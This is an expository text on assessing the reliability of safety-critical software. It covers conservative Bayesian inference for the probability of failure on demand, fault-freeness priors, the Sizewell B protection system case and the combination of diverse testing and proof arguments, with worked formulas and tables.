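However, most regulators would not accept a high probability of fault-freeness by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a 90% probability of having no catastrophic faults would, taken literally, meet the rule that catastrophic failures must not be expected in the life of an aircraft type. But if software with such faults failed on 1% of flights, the risk on the first flight would be 10% of 1%, or one in a thousand, which no airline would accept. The assessor also needs evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it had faults. Testing can supply this evidence because the limit it has to demonstrate is far less strict than one in a billion.

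Much depends on whether a fault means a departure from the specification or from the real requirement. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds and aquaplaned. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless both main landing gears were compressed, as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground. Reverse thrust was unavailable for nine seconds, and the aircraft overran the runway. According to the National Research Council, the software met its specification flawlessly. But it did not meet the real requirement, which was to block reverse thrust only in the air.

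Strigini and Povyakalo therefore define faults in terms of the safety requirements in the actual context of use. This makes the claim meaningful but harder to support, since much process evidence is about whether the code matches the specification. Mathematical proof has the same limitation. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and that it may also contain errors. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem at the time.

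### Where the probability could come from

An assessor might use the way developers checked the software to estimate the probability that it is fault-free. For example, if programs of a certain kind have five faults on average before verification, and verification finds 99% of them, an average of 0.05 faults remain. If the number of remaining faults follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the chance that there are none is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. But knowing that verification finds 99% of faults requires knowing how many faults earlier programs really had, and Strigini and Povyakalo point out that nobody can be certain of that.

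The other source is the record of earlier products from the same process. Again, nobody can be certain that these were fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that a product with a long failure-free record, after stringent scrutiny, very probably has a pfd of zero or close to it. The difference may not matter in practice, because a program with a pfd of one in a billion has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during 10,000 demands.

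Zhao and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They imagine all the programs that a given process could produce for a given kind of problem, and treat each project as a random draw from them. Let θ be the fraction of draws that are fault-free. In their simplest example, every faulty product has the same known pfd, π. A product then survives n demands with probability θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)ⁿ, and the chance that k products all do so is

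[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)ⁿ]ᵏ

The assessor does not know θ but can say something about it in advance. In the example, the assessor has a 5% doubt that θ is at least 0.9 and a 10% doubt that it is at least 0.99. Many full priors fit these two statements, and Zhao and colleagues use the one that leaves the most doubt once the record is in. The 5% doubt then changes as follows:

| Earlier products | Clean demands for each | pfd of a faulty product | Doubt that θ is at least 0.9 |
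|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 4.96% |

A product with a pfd of 0.001 would almost certainly fail within 10,000 demands, so longer records for the same ten products add almost nothing. Records from more products help a great deal, but developers rarely have 50 comparable systems. In the last row, a faulty product would survive 10,000 demands 99% of the time, so the assessor learns almost nothing from ten clean records.

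The result also depends on how much the assessor is willing to state beforehand. If the assessor states only the 5% doubt, no amount of failure-free operation reduces it, because the least favourable prior puts all the belief at or just below θ = 0.9, and the record fits both possibilities equally well.

In reality, faulty products do not all have one known pfd. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced π with R, the chance that a product of the process has faults but still survives n demands. With only one statement about θ and one about R, clean records can increase the doubt. In one example, ten clean records raise it from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the records are evidence against any process that produces unreliable products. In the worst case, the process whose probability rises most as a result produces only reliable products, but slightly fewer than 90% of them are fault-free.

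To get useful results, the assessor has to make two statements about θ and one about R, and set an upper limit that R certainly does not exceed. With that limit at 6%, ten clean products reduce the doubt from 5% to 3.5%, and 50 reduce it to 0.8%. In two of the eight examples the doubt still rises, in one case because the limit on R is nearly 10%. It is hard to see how an assessor could be certain of such a limit, since it concerns the faults that a long clean record fails to reveal.

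Zhao and colleagues offer the model partly as a framework for negotiation. A nuclear operator would put forward the seven numbers behind its confidence in a program rather than just assert that confidence. The operator and the regulator would first agree on the bounds for θ and R, then argue about how confident anyone can be in each.

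## How can a partial prior belief be combined with failure-free operation?

Bayes' theorem needs a complete prior, which an operator and a regulator do not have if they agree on only a few numbers. An assessor can perhaps defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005", and another about the chance that the program is fault-free.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from statements like these. Many full priors are consistent with them, and these priors lead to different results after the same operating record. CBI takes the worst of those results. The assessor does not have to try each prior, because in the cases below a proof shows the form of the worst one.

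### What experts can say about a pfd

People tend to judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Strigini and Povyakalo give weather forecasters and bookmakers as examples. An expert in critical software deals with comparatively few products, and nobody ever learns the true pfd of the most reliable ones.

*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes an experiment with 12 experts on safety systems from several European countries. The experts heard a 20-minute presentation about a safety function, asked for further information, saw what the others had received, and could then discuss their judgements. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that its pfd was below 0.01, but their beliefs implied an average pfd of about 0.01.

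The average was so high because the beliefs were skewed. A pfd cannot be less than zero, but it can be many times higher than expected. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a probability distribution whose most likely value is 0.003. If the distribution is wide enough to give a one-in-three chance that the pfd is above 0.01, its average is about 0.01.

This average matters because it is the probability that the system will fail on the next demand, given everything the assessor believes about the pfd:

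P(failure on the next demand) = ∫ p f(p) dp

An engineer can enter this value in a plant-wide risk calculation as if it were the true pfd, so we can call it the usable pfd.

### The worst case before any testing

Bishop and colleagues recall that people discussing Sizewell B seemed at one stage to argue that, because they were reasonably confident the pfd was better than one in ten thousand, they could make the weaker claim of one in a thousand and treat it as true because it was so cautious. The researchers wanted to know whether such reasoning is ever sound.

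Suppose the assessor says only that the pfd is below y, with confidence 1 − x. To make the usable pfd as high as possible, put all the confidence at y itself and all the doubt at 1, which is a system that fails every time. The result is

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

The doubt x counts as much as the claim y, and in practice x is usually far larger. To use a pfd of 0.001, an assessor would have to be 99.91% confident that the true figure is below 0.0001. For a requirement of 0.00001, the assessor would have to be more than 99.999% confident. Bloomfield and colleagues thought it unlikely that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

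The formula also gives pessimistic results for ordinary opinions. A statement like the nine experts', 90% confidence that the pfd is below 0.01, gives a usable pfd of 0.109, about eleven times the average implied by their fuller beliefs. So the reasoning at Sizewell B can be valid, but without an operating record it needs far more confidence than experts normally have.

### What a clean record adds

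A system that fails every time cannot get through even one demand, so a single clean demand rules out that worst case. Bishop and colleagues prove that the new worst prior still consists of two lumps of probability. The confidence 1 − x stays at y, while the doubt x moves from 1 down to some value z. After n clean demands, the usable pfd is

h(z) = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

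and z is whichever value makes this largest. If z is high, the system would almost certainly have failed by now, so the record has removed nearly all the doubt. If z is close to y, most of the doubt remains but it does little harm. The most damaging value lies in between, close to 1/n when the doubt is small.

With y = 0.0005 and 99% confidence, the usable pfd before testing is 0.0105, nearly all of it due to the 1% chance that the system always fails. After 50 failure-free demands, the worst value of z is about 0.02, which corresponds to a system that fails about once in 50 demands. Such a system has a 36% chance of completing them without failure, so the doubt shrinks from 1% to about 0.37%. Because the remaining doubt is both smaller and about a system that fails far less often, the usable pfd falls to 0.00057.

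The next table shows how the result depends on the assessor's initial confidence that the pfd is below 0.0005. The 99% and 90% figures are from Bishop and colleagues, and the same formula gives the figures for 50%. With a uniform prior, the usable pfd after n clean demands is 1/(n + 2).

| Clean demands | 99% confident | 90% confident | 50% confident | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
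| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.0042 | 0.027 | 0.083 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.0013 | 0.0060 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.00054 | 0.00089 | 0.0033 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00054 | 0.00078 | 0.0010 |

Once n is more than a few dozen, the usable pfd is close to y + c/n, where c depends only on the initial confidence. The value of c is about 0.004 at 99% confidence, 0.04 at 90% and 0.28 at 50%. To bring the usable pfd down to 0.001, an assessor needs 7 failure-free demands when starting at 99% confidence, about 80 at 90%, about 560 at 50%, and 998 with the uniform prior.

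The Sizewell B reasoning looks much better when combined with some representative testing. Someone who is 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than one in ten thousand could use a pfd of one in a thousand after only 44 failure-free demands.

Assessors' opinions of the process evidence can change the amount of testing required by a factor of 80, and such short tests cannot show which assessor was right. A system with a pfd of 0.005, ten times worse than the assessor believes likely, would pass 80 demands without failure two times out of three. The prior must also exclude the failure-free demands, because an assessor whose 90% confidence already reflects a good test run would count that run twice.

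### Getting below y

The usable pfd in this model never falls below y, however long the failure-free record becomes. The assessor has said how much probability lies below y but not where, so the worst prior puts all of it at y. Failure-free demands can shift belief from z to y but no lower, because this prior has no probability below y.

After 10,000 failure-free demands, the uniform prior gives a usable pfd of 0.0001. An assessor who began with 99% confidence in 0.0005 still has a figure of 0.0005, even though they started with a far better opinion of the system. Bishop and colleagues thought most real experts would expect the figure to keep falling, and that the model was too conservative to represent those experts' beliefs.

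The assessor could make a second statement about a smaller pfd, but that requires estimating a small probability in the tail of the distribution, which experts do badly. Bishop and colleagues thought experts would be more comfortable stating a probability F that the program is fault-free, which process evidence can support directly.

The worst prior then has three lumps: F at zero, 1 − x − F at y, and x at z. A fault-free program adds nothing to the chance of failure but always survives the test, so F appears by itself only in the denominator:

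usable pfd = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x − F) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x − F) + (1 − z)ⁿx + F]

For the assessor who is 90% confident in 0.0005 and has seen 1,000 clean demands, the usable pfd is 0.00054 without a statement about fault-freeness. It falls to about 0.00045 if F is 0.1, and to 0.00004 if F is 0.9. (Bishop and colleagues print 0.00044 for F = 0.1, slightly less than their formula gives.) Even an F of 0.1 removes the floor, so the usable pfd keeps falling towards zero as clean demands accumulate.

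In all these cases, the assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the assessor divides that 90% between "no faults" and "faults that rarely matter". With F = 0.9, all of it goes to "no faults", so the assessor is claiming that the program either is fault-free or has a pfd above 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues conceded that such a strong belief that the program is fault-free might seem unreasonable.

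### Surviving a long future

The operator of a system with a long life ahead may care more about all the demands to come than about the next one. Strigini and Povyakalo ask the assessor only for F, not for how likely the program would be to fail if it contained faults. They seek a lower bound on the probability that a system which has survived n demands will survive another t.

The worst prior again turns out to be simple, with all the remaining probability 1 − F at a single pfd q. The chance of survival is

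R = [F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] / [F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ]

If q is close to 1, the clean record practically proves that the program is fault-free, and if q is close to 0, a faulty program will probably survive anyway. The minimum is somewhere in between, and it has an exact formula when the future is as long as the past. Write s for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty program survives the past demands:

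R = [F + (1 − F)s²] / [F + (1 − F)s]

This is smallest when s = √F / (1 + √F), which gives

R = 2√F / (1 + √F)

So a prior of 0.5 gives at least an 83% chance of running without failure for as long again, and a prior of 0.9 gives at least 97%. These bounds depend only on the ratio of future to past demands, not on their absolute number. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system in a car model. If F is 0.5 and the whole fleet has run for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is above 80%, provided the fleet stays the same size.

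The same calculation for other horizons gives these worst cases:

| Future compared with past | F = 0.1 | F = 0.5 | F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 90% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 48% | 83% | 97% |
| Ten times as long | 16% | 60% | 93% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 50% | 90% |

With a flat prior on the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini found that a system that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running for as long again without failure. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) guarantees at least the same chance if F, the prior probability that the program is fault-free, is only one in nine. For longer periods of future operation, the guaranteed probability falls towards F, so the failure-free record eventually adds almost nothing to the prior belief.

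The top row of the table suits protection systems, which face few real demands. If a system will meet 100 demands in its life and has passed 1,000 in tests, even F = 0.5 supports a 97% chance of a lifetime without failure. Mass-produced equipment is closer to the bottom of the table, because its future operation may far exceed any test. The claim then depends almost entirely on F, and therefore on the process evidence used to justify F.

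### A prior that nobody holds

An obvious objection to CBI is that no reasonable assessor believes its worst-case priors, such as one in which a program's pfd can only be exactly 0.0005 or exactly 0.02.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reply that the assessor's beliefs are the statements themselves, not these priors. The lumps of probability show the worst conclusion the statements allow. If that conclusion seems absurd, the assessor must know something that they left out of the statements.

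The assessor could then add an upper limit on the pfd. For instance, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an assessor who is sure that the true pfd is at most 100 times the claimed bound, y. The assessor then assigns the doubt to a pfd of 100y instead of 1. With y = 0.0005 and 99% confidence, this lowers the usable pfd from 0.0105 to just under 0.001 before any testing. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a limit is harder to defend. The assessor needs evidence about the cases in which their own judgement has failed.

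Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, turn the idea of adding beliefs into a procedure. They look for the worst case for a different quantity, the probability that the program is fault-free. If the assessor has stated F and a doubt x that the pfd is below y, the worst prior puts F at zero, x at y, and everything else at a pfd so close to zero that no test could tell the difference. After n clean demands, the probability of fault-freeness is

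F / [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ]

This probability never exceeds F/(1 − x), however large n becomes. With F = 0.9, x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, it rises from 90% to 92.9% after 1,000 failure-free demands and can never exceed 94.7%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore discard priors that they think a reasonable assessor would reject. They remove any prior with a lump of probability at a non-zero pfd, since it would be strange to give a 20% chance to a pfd of exactly 0.1234. They also require every pfd to be possible. As an illustration, they then restrict the rest of the curve to the beta family, a flexible set of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. This hardly helps, because the worst remaining curves are U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1. Once they also exclude the U-shaped curves, 10,000 failure-free demands raise the probability of fault-freeness from 90% to 99.3%.

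The assessor has to do this pruning before seeing the test results. Pruning afterwards would mean changing the prior because the answer was unwelcome, which Bayesian inference does not permit.

Even then, the improvement depends on an assumption about faulty programs. Under the worst curve left after the pruning in this example, a faulty program has only about a 0.07% chance of having a pfd below one in a million. This nearly rules out faulty programs that would almost never fail, which are the ones a long clean record cannot distinguish from fault-free programs. An assessor might reject U-shaped curves as a matter of taste without noticing how strong a claim that is. Zhao and colleagues stated that they did not claim their numbers were realistic.

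Regulators can still use the extreme priors. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest comparing the worst-case result with the result from the prior an operator proposes. The gap shows how much of the operator's claim depends on the shape of that prior, and the regulator can then ask for the evidence behind it.

### Conservative about what?

A prior that is cautious for one purpose may be optimistic for another. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is no worse than 0.0005, and that 90% includes a 50% probability that the program is fault-free. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the prior that yields the worst usable pfd gives a probability of about 65% that the program is fault-free. The prior that Zhao and colleagues identified fits the same beliefs but gives 52%, and no further testing could raise that above 56%.

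Bishop and colleagues noted that, under their prior, confidence in fault-freeness approaches certainty as the failure-free record grows. This is true of that prior but is not a conservative claim. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using their own worst-case prior for anything except the survival probability for which they derived it.

The difference is even larger for a confidence level. The assessor who was 90% confident in a pfd of one in ten thousand needed 44 clean demands to use a pfd of one in a thousand. Suppose the regulator instead wants 99% confidence that the pfd is below one in a thousand. The worst prior now puts the 10% doubt at exactly that value, where clean demands reduce it slowly, and the assessor needs 2,663 of them. Without any prior, the assessor would need 4,603, so process evidence saves about 40% of the testing, compared with more than 95% for the usable pfd.

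Bishop and colleagues say it would be incorrect to calculate the chance of surviving m demands as (1 − usable pfd)^m. This particular error is on the safe side, because averaging over the possible pfds always gives a chance of survival at least as high.

The uniform prior is more misleading because it starts out very pessimistic but turns optimistic after a short clean record. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 50% chance of being fault-free and, if it is faulty, treats every pfd as equally likely. A faulty program would then fail on half of all demands on average, but programs that bad fail almost at once, so a short clean record nearly rules them out. After 1,000 clean demands, the assessor would put the chance of surviving another 1,000 at 99.95%, while the worst-case prior with the same chance of being fault-free gives 83%. Strigini and Povyakalo call the uniform prior's initial conservatism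 deceptive.

### The general problem

Long before CBI, statisticians studied similar questions in robust Bayesian statistics, which examines how much an answer changes when the prior or the statistical model changes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to tests that may influence one another, and describes CBI and robust Bayesian statistics as closely related.

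A robust analysis usually calculates both the highest and the lowest answer that a set of priors allows. If the gap is small, the choice among those priors hardly matters. CBI tests only whether the worst answer is acceptable. Salako and Muhammad compare this to a decision rule for accepting or rejecting a system, in which the decision-maker judges each option by its worst expected result.

Most explicit solutions in CBI had covered special cases, each with its own method of proof. Salako and Muhammad solve a general version. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and gives each a probability, and the operating record may include failures. The quantity of interest is the chance of surviving the next m demands. When there have been no failures, a single pfd value lowers this chance the most, and the worst prior puts the probability in each interval as close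 to that value as the interval allows. As the intervals narrow, the probability has less room to move, and the answer approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

An example from Salako and Muhammad shows how much the unstated shape of a prior can matter. The assessor wants a 99% chance that the system will survive the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, this requires 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this prior gives to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴, CBI requires 46,861. The uniform prior spreads the probability above 10⁻⁴ evenly up to 1, mostly over pfds so high that testing would soon reveal them, whereas the worst prior consistent with the three probabilities keeps it near the pfds that are hardest to detect.

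A single failure undermines any claim based on fault-freeness. It reduces F to zero, and if the assessor has stated no other prior belief, the worst-case pfd is close to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result on the grounds that when a supposedly fault-free product fails, people normally withdraw it and look for the fault, so the earlier argument no longer provides any support.

An assessor can keep some assurance after a failure only if they had already given some probability to a middle range of pfds that are low but above zero. Salako and Muhammad show that with only two intervals, the worst-case chance of survival is zero after one failure, however many successes surround it. With the three intervals in their example, one failure raises the total number of demands needed from 46,861 to 52,320. But if the middle range extended above about 0.0002, no amount of failure-free operation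 after a failure would be enough.

Claims of ultra-high reliability have to depend mostly on the assessor's partial statements. An assessor who states only F = 0.9 needs about 39 million failure-free demands to reach a usable pfd of one in a billion. With F = 0.5 the assessor needs about 280 million, and with a uniform prior a billion. Salako and Muhammad accept that CBI can help with such requirements only if the assessor's statements strongly influence the result. They leave open how best to obtain those statements from several different kinds of evidence, and Salako and Zhao call the elicitation of priors an open problem for Bayesian methods in general.

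## Do two different arguments give more confidence than one?

Conservative Bayesian inference puts process evidence into a prior and updates it with the operating record. Safety engineers more often use the two kinds of evidence in separate arguments, called argument legs, for the same claim. They hope that one leg will still hold if another turns out to be unsound.

In the standard example, one leg is statistical testing, in which the program handles several thousand representative demands without failure. This suggests that its pfd is below one in a thousand. The other leg is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which suggests that it has no faults at all. The testing leg depends on the assumption that the oracle doesn't miss failures, and the proof leg depends on the assumption that the specification is correct. An assessor with both legs can hope that at least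 one of these assumptions is true.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) reports several other combinations in use. British rules for air traffic equipment paired a complex main argument with a deliberately simple one that covered its most serious weaknesses. In other cases, two teams analysed the same evidence without communicating. There was no agreement about which arrangement was best, and no theory of how much confidence any of them added. That matters because assurance takes a lot of work. A safety-critical system of about 20,000 lines of code on the Paris RER railway required 100 person-years of it.

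### The two legs at Sizewell B

The safety case for Sizewell B's primary protection system had two legs, one concerning the quality of the design and production process and the other direct examination of the finished software. Experts could not agree that they supported a pfd of 0.0001, so the regulators accepted 0.001 instead. Later testing supported the 0.001 figure.

Nobody had quantified the confidence that either leg, or both together, justified. A study group set up after the licensing discussed this gap. British operators already had to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and according to Bishop and colleagues, the group considered a matching duty to be as confident as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted this duty by 2011, but their 2006 principles required independent checks on the finished software and extra measures to address any specific weakness in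 the production process. A 1996 British defence standard also recommended two-legged arguments but gave no guidance on how much confidence the extra leg adds.

### Why more tests cannot remove doubt about an assumption

Bloomfield and Littlewood treat a leg as a claim, some evidence and some assumptions. Let α be the doubt that remains when the evidence is favourable and the assumptions are true, and let p be the assumption doubt. A cautious assessor treats the claim as false whenever an assumption is false, so

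doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p

After 4,603 failure-free demands, α is 0.01. With a 1% doubt about the assumptions, the total doubt is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199. More tests of the same kind reduce only α, so they cannot bring the total below 0.01.

For the proof leg, α is zero because a correct proof from a correct specification makes the conclusion certain, so all of the doubt about this leg is assumption doubt.

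### What a second leg adds

With two legs, the assessor loses all support for the claim only if both sets of assumptions are false. Let r be the probability of that. Suppose both legs are statistical, with the same α and p, and the assessor cautiously gives two sound legs no more credit than one. Then

doubt ≤ α(1 − r) + r

This is the single-leg formula with r in place of p. If one leg is a proof instead, the claim is certain whenever the proof's assumption holds. Doubt remains only when that assumption is false, and the bound becomes

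doubt ≤ α(p − r) + r

Bloomfield and Littlewood use α = 0.1 and p = 0.1, so a testing leg alone gives 81% confidence and a proof leg alone gives 90%. They calculated the 98.1% and the figures for two testing legs below. The other figures follow from the same formula.

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Two testing legs | Testing and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (they always fail together) | 81% | 90% |
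| 0.05 | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.01 (they fail independently) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 0 (they never fail together) | 90% | 99% |

If the two legs' assumptions always fail together, using both legs gives no more confidence than the better one alone. The table also depends on how much confidence two legs give when both are sound. If two sound legs made the claim certain, two independent testing legs would give 97.2% confidence instead of 89.1%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood thought that assumption was probably too optimistic.

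The two arguments are unlikely to be completely independent. If engineers discover that the tests did not represent real operation, they have learned that the team misunderstood the plant, so they should also trust the formal specification less. The evidence can also link the arguments, because a single failure in testing refutes a proof that the program has no faults. Engineers might choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but Bloomfield and Littlewood expected that these would have to be weaker, and weaker assumptions need more evidence to support the same claim.

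Having different people check a result also has limits. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study by Henrion and Fischhoff of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world repeated and reviewed each other's work but were still overconfident about the accuracy of their values.

### Why multiplying the doubts can mislead

Bloomfield and Littlewood define two legs as independent when their combined doubt is the product of their separate doubts, by analogy with independent failures in a system. If each leg gives 90% confidence and the legs are independent in this sense, the combined doubt is 10% of 10%, or 1%, which gives 99% confidence.

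Multiplying the doubts left by each leg can overstate confidence even if the evidence for the two legs is independent, because both figures include the assessor's initial confidence. Suppose the assessor starts out 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1, and either leg alone would raise that to 90%, or 9 to 1. Each leg multiplies the odds by 2.25, so together they give 4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or about 20 to 1, which is 95% confidence. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives a 1% doubt, or 99% confidence, because it counts the initial 80% twice.

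### A model of both legs

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a model that includes the assessor's initial beliefs and the links between the legs. It is a Bayesian belief network, which represents uncertain facts as variables and specifies which of them directly affect which others. There are six variables:

| Variable | What it depends on directly |
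|---|---|
| Whether the specification is correct | Nothing else in the model |
| Whether the oracle is correct | The specification |
| The program's pfd | The specification |
| Whether testing shows any failures | The pfd and the oracle |
| Whether the program passes verification | The pfd and the specification |
| Whether the assessor accepts the claim | The test and verification results |

The claim is that the pfd is no higher than 0.001. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every program passes verification against a wrong specification. Verification against a correct specification can still pass a faulty program or reject a fault-free one. An assessor has to supply 12 numbers to calculate the doubt that remains when both legs succeed.

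The link between the specification and the oracle is especially important. In one example, the assessor has a 20% doubt about the specification, verification makes no mistakes when the specification is correct, and the program passes 4,602 tests. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.00022. If the oracle is always wrong in that case, that doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as high, even though the assessor's doubt about the specification is still 20%.

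A more moderate link between the two arguments still removes much of the benefit of combining them. In another example, the assessor is 80% confident in each of the specification and the oracle, but the oracle has only a 50% chance of being right if the specification is wrong. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and both together leave 0.062. Adding verification to the tests removes only about a sixth of the doubt.

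### The example with a two-thirds reduction

In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, the doubt is 0.12 with either argument alone and 0.045 with both, a reduction to slightly more than a third. They describe the specification and oracle as positively associated, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities they print give −0.075. The oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, but only 38% of the time when the specification is correct.

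The published doubts match these printed probabilities. Keeping the assessor's overall confidence at 65% in the specification and 50% in the oracle, and changing only the association between them, gives the following results:

| Chance that the oracle is right if the specification is wrong | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (as printed) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 50% (no association) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
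| 29% (positive association) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

With the positive association the paper describes, adding testing to verification removes only about a quarter of the doubt. The two-thirds reduction assumes that a wrong specification makes the oracle more trustworthy. An assessor would need an unusual reason to believe that, so the two-thirds figure is a poor guide to what a second argument normally adds.

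### When good news lowers confidence

A clean test record can make an assessor less confident even when the argument has only one leg. In an example from Littlewood and Wright, an assessor's confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 falls from 99.6% to 67% after 17,921 failure-free tests.

This happens because the record is better than the assessor expected. The assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct, and if it is, they expect an average pfd of about 0.0004. That should have produced about seven failures. Either the program is much better than they thought or the oracle is missing failures, so the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. Since the assessor thinks that a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, and that a wrong specification tends to produce a worse program, confidence in the pfd falls too.

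*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography. It shows that when a hidden common fault is possible, more unanimous evidence can reduce confidence.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each reviewer approves a sound design 90% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that all of them are using a faulty checklist that approves everything. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the design is sound will be almost 98% confident after seven straight approvals. That confidence falls to 93% after 20 straight approvals and 60% after 50. With a working checklist, 50 reviewers should raise about five objections even to a sound design, so the lack of any suggests that the checklist is faulty.

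### A second leg that makes things worse

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which each leg raises confidence by itself, but adding verification to a successful test lowers it:

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001 | Probability that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.034% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 failure-free tests | 99.96% | 0.042% |
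| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

The assessor in this example is almost certain that the specification is correct but thinks that, even then, the program has just under a 1% chance of being fault-free. Verification against a correct specification almost never passes a faulty program, and it rejects about 12% of fault-free ones, so the chance of a pass is about 0.85%. Every program passes verification against a wrong specification, which makes a pass about 118 times more likely than with a correct one. A pass therefore raises the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong from a tiny value to nearly 4%.

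With no tests, passing verification raises confidence from 80% to 96.6% despite the extra doubt about the specification, because a program that passes is almost certainly fault-free if the specification is correct. After 10,006 clean tests, there is almost no doubt left about the pfd if the oracle works, so verification adds little. But verification also raises the probability that the specification and the oracle are both wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If both are wrong, neither leg provides any evidence about the pfd, and the assessor would give a probability of about 88% that it is above 0.001.

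In their explanation, Littlewood and Wright emphasise that the clean tests had already weakened the assessor's trust in the oracle, and through it in the specification. That effect is small here. The tests raise doubt about the specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, and the verification result causes most of the loss of confidence.

They accept that some beliefs in this example look unrealistic, such as the near certainty about the specification, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold beliefs that lead to a reversal. The pessimistic assumption that everything passes against a wrong specification also strengthens the effect. A real verification team might notice a badly wrong specification.

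Littlewood and Wright searched for the opposite case, in which failure-free tests lower the confidence gained from a successful verification, and found none. They did find one in which 19,921 clean tests raised it only from 67.018% to 67.025%. For a claim that the program is fault-free, they could prove that clean tests never do harm. A fault-free program always produces a clean record in their model, so

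P(fault-free | clean record) = P(fault-free) / P(clean record)

The denominator cannot exceed one, so the probability cannot fall. The same proof works if the program has already passed verification. It is therefore safer to combine testing with a claim that a program is fault-free than with a claim about its pfd.

### Does varied evidence always give stronger support?

Philosophers of science have debated a more general version of this problem. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal.

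Stegenga and Menon (2017) argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that people often rely on the wrong kind of independence. Scientists usually look for ontic independence, where the lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. A lack of it does cause problems. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists used several methods to observe "mesosomes", supposed structures inside bacteria, but the methods shared a technique for preparing the samples. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts.

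But ontic independence is not enough to guarantee that two arguments give more confidence than one. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% among the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. However, only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. The hair and blood tests share no assumptions that could explain this.

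A second piece of supporting evidence is guaranteed to raise confidence if the two pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one result does not help us predict the other. The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the pieces are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and if both ratios are above one, the product is larger than either. Stegenga and Menon point out that researchers rarely know enough to confirm conditional independence.

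The results of testing and proof are not generally independent, even with a perfect specification and oracle. Someone who knows only that the pfd is below 0.001 does not know whether it is zero or 0.0009. A program with a pfd of zero is more likely to pass both verification and a long test, so passing one makes passing the other more likely. In Littlewood and Wright's model, the two results become independent for someone who knows the exact pfd and also knows either whether the specification is correct or whether the oracle is.

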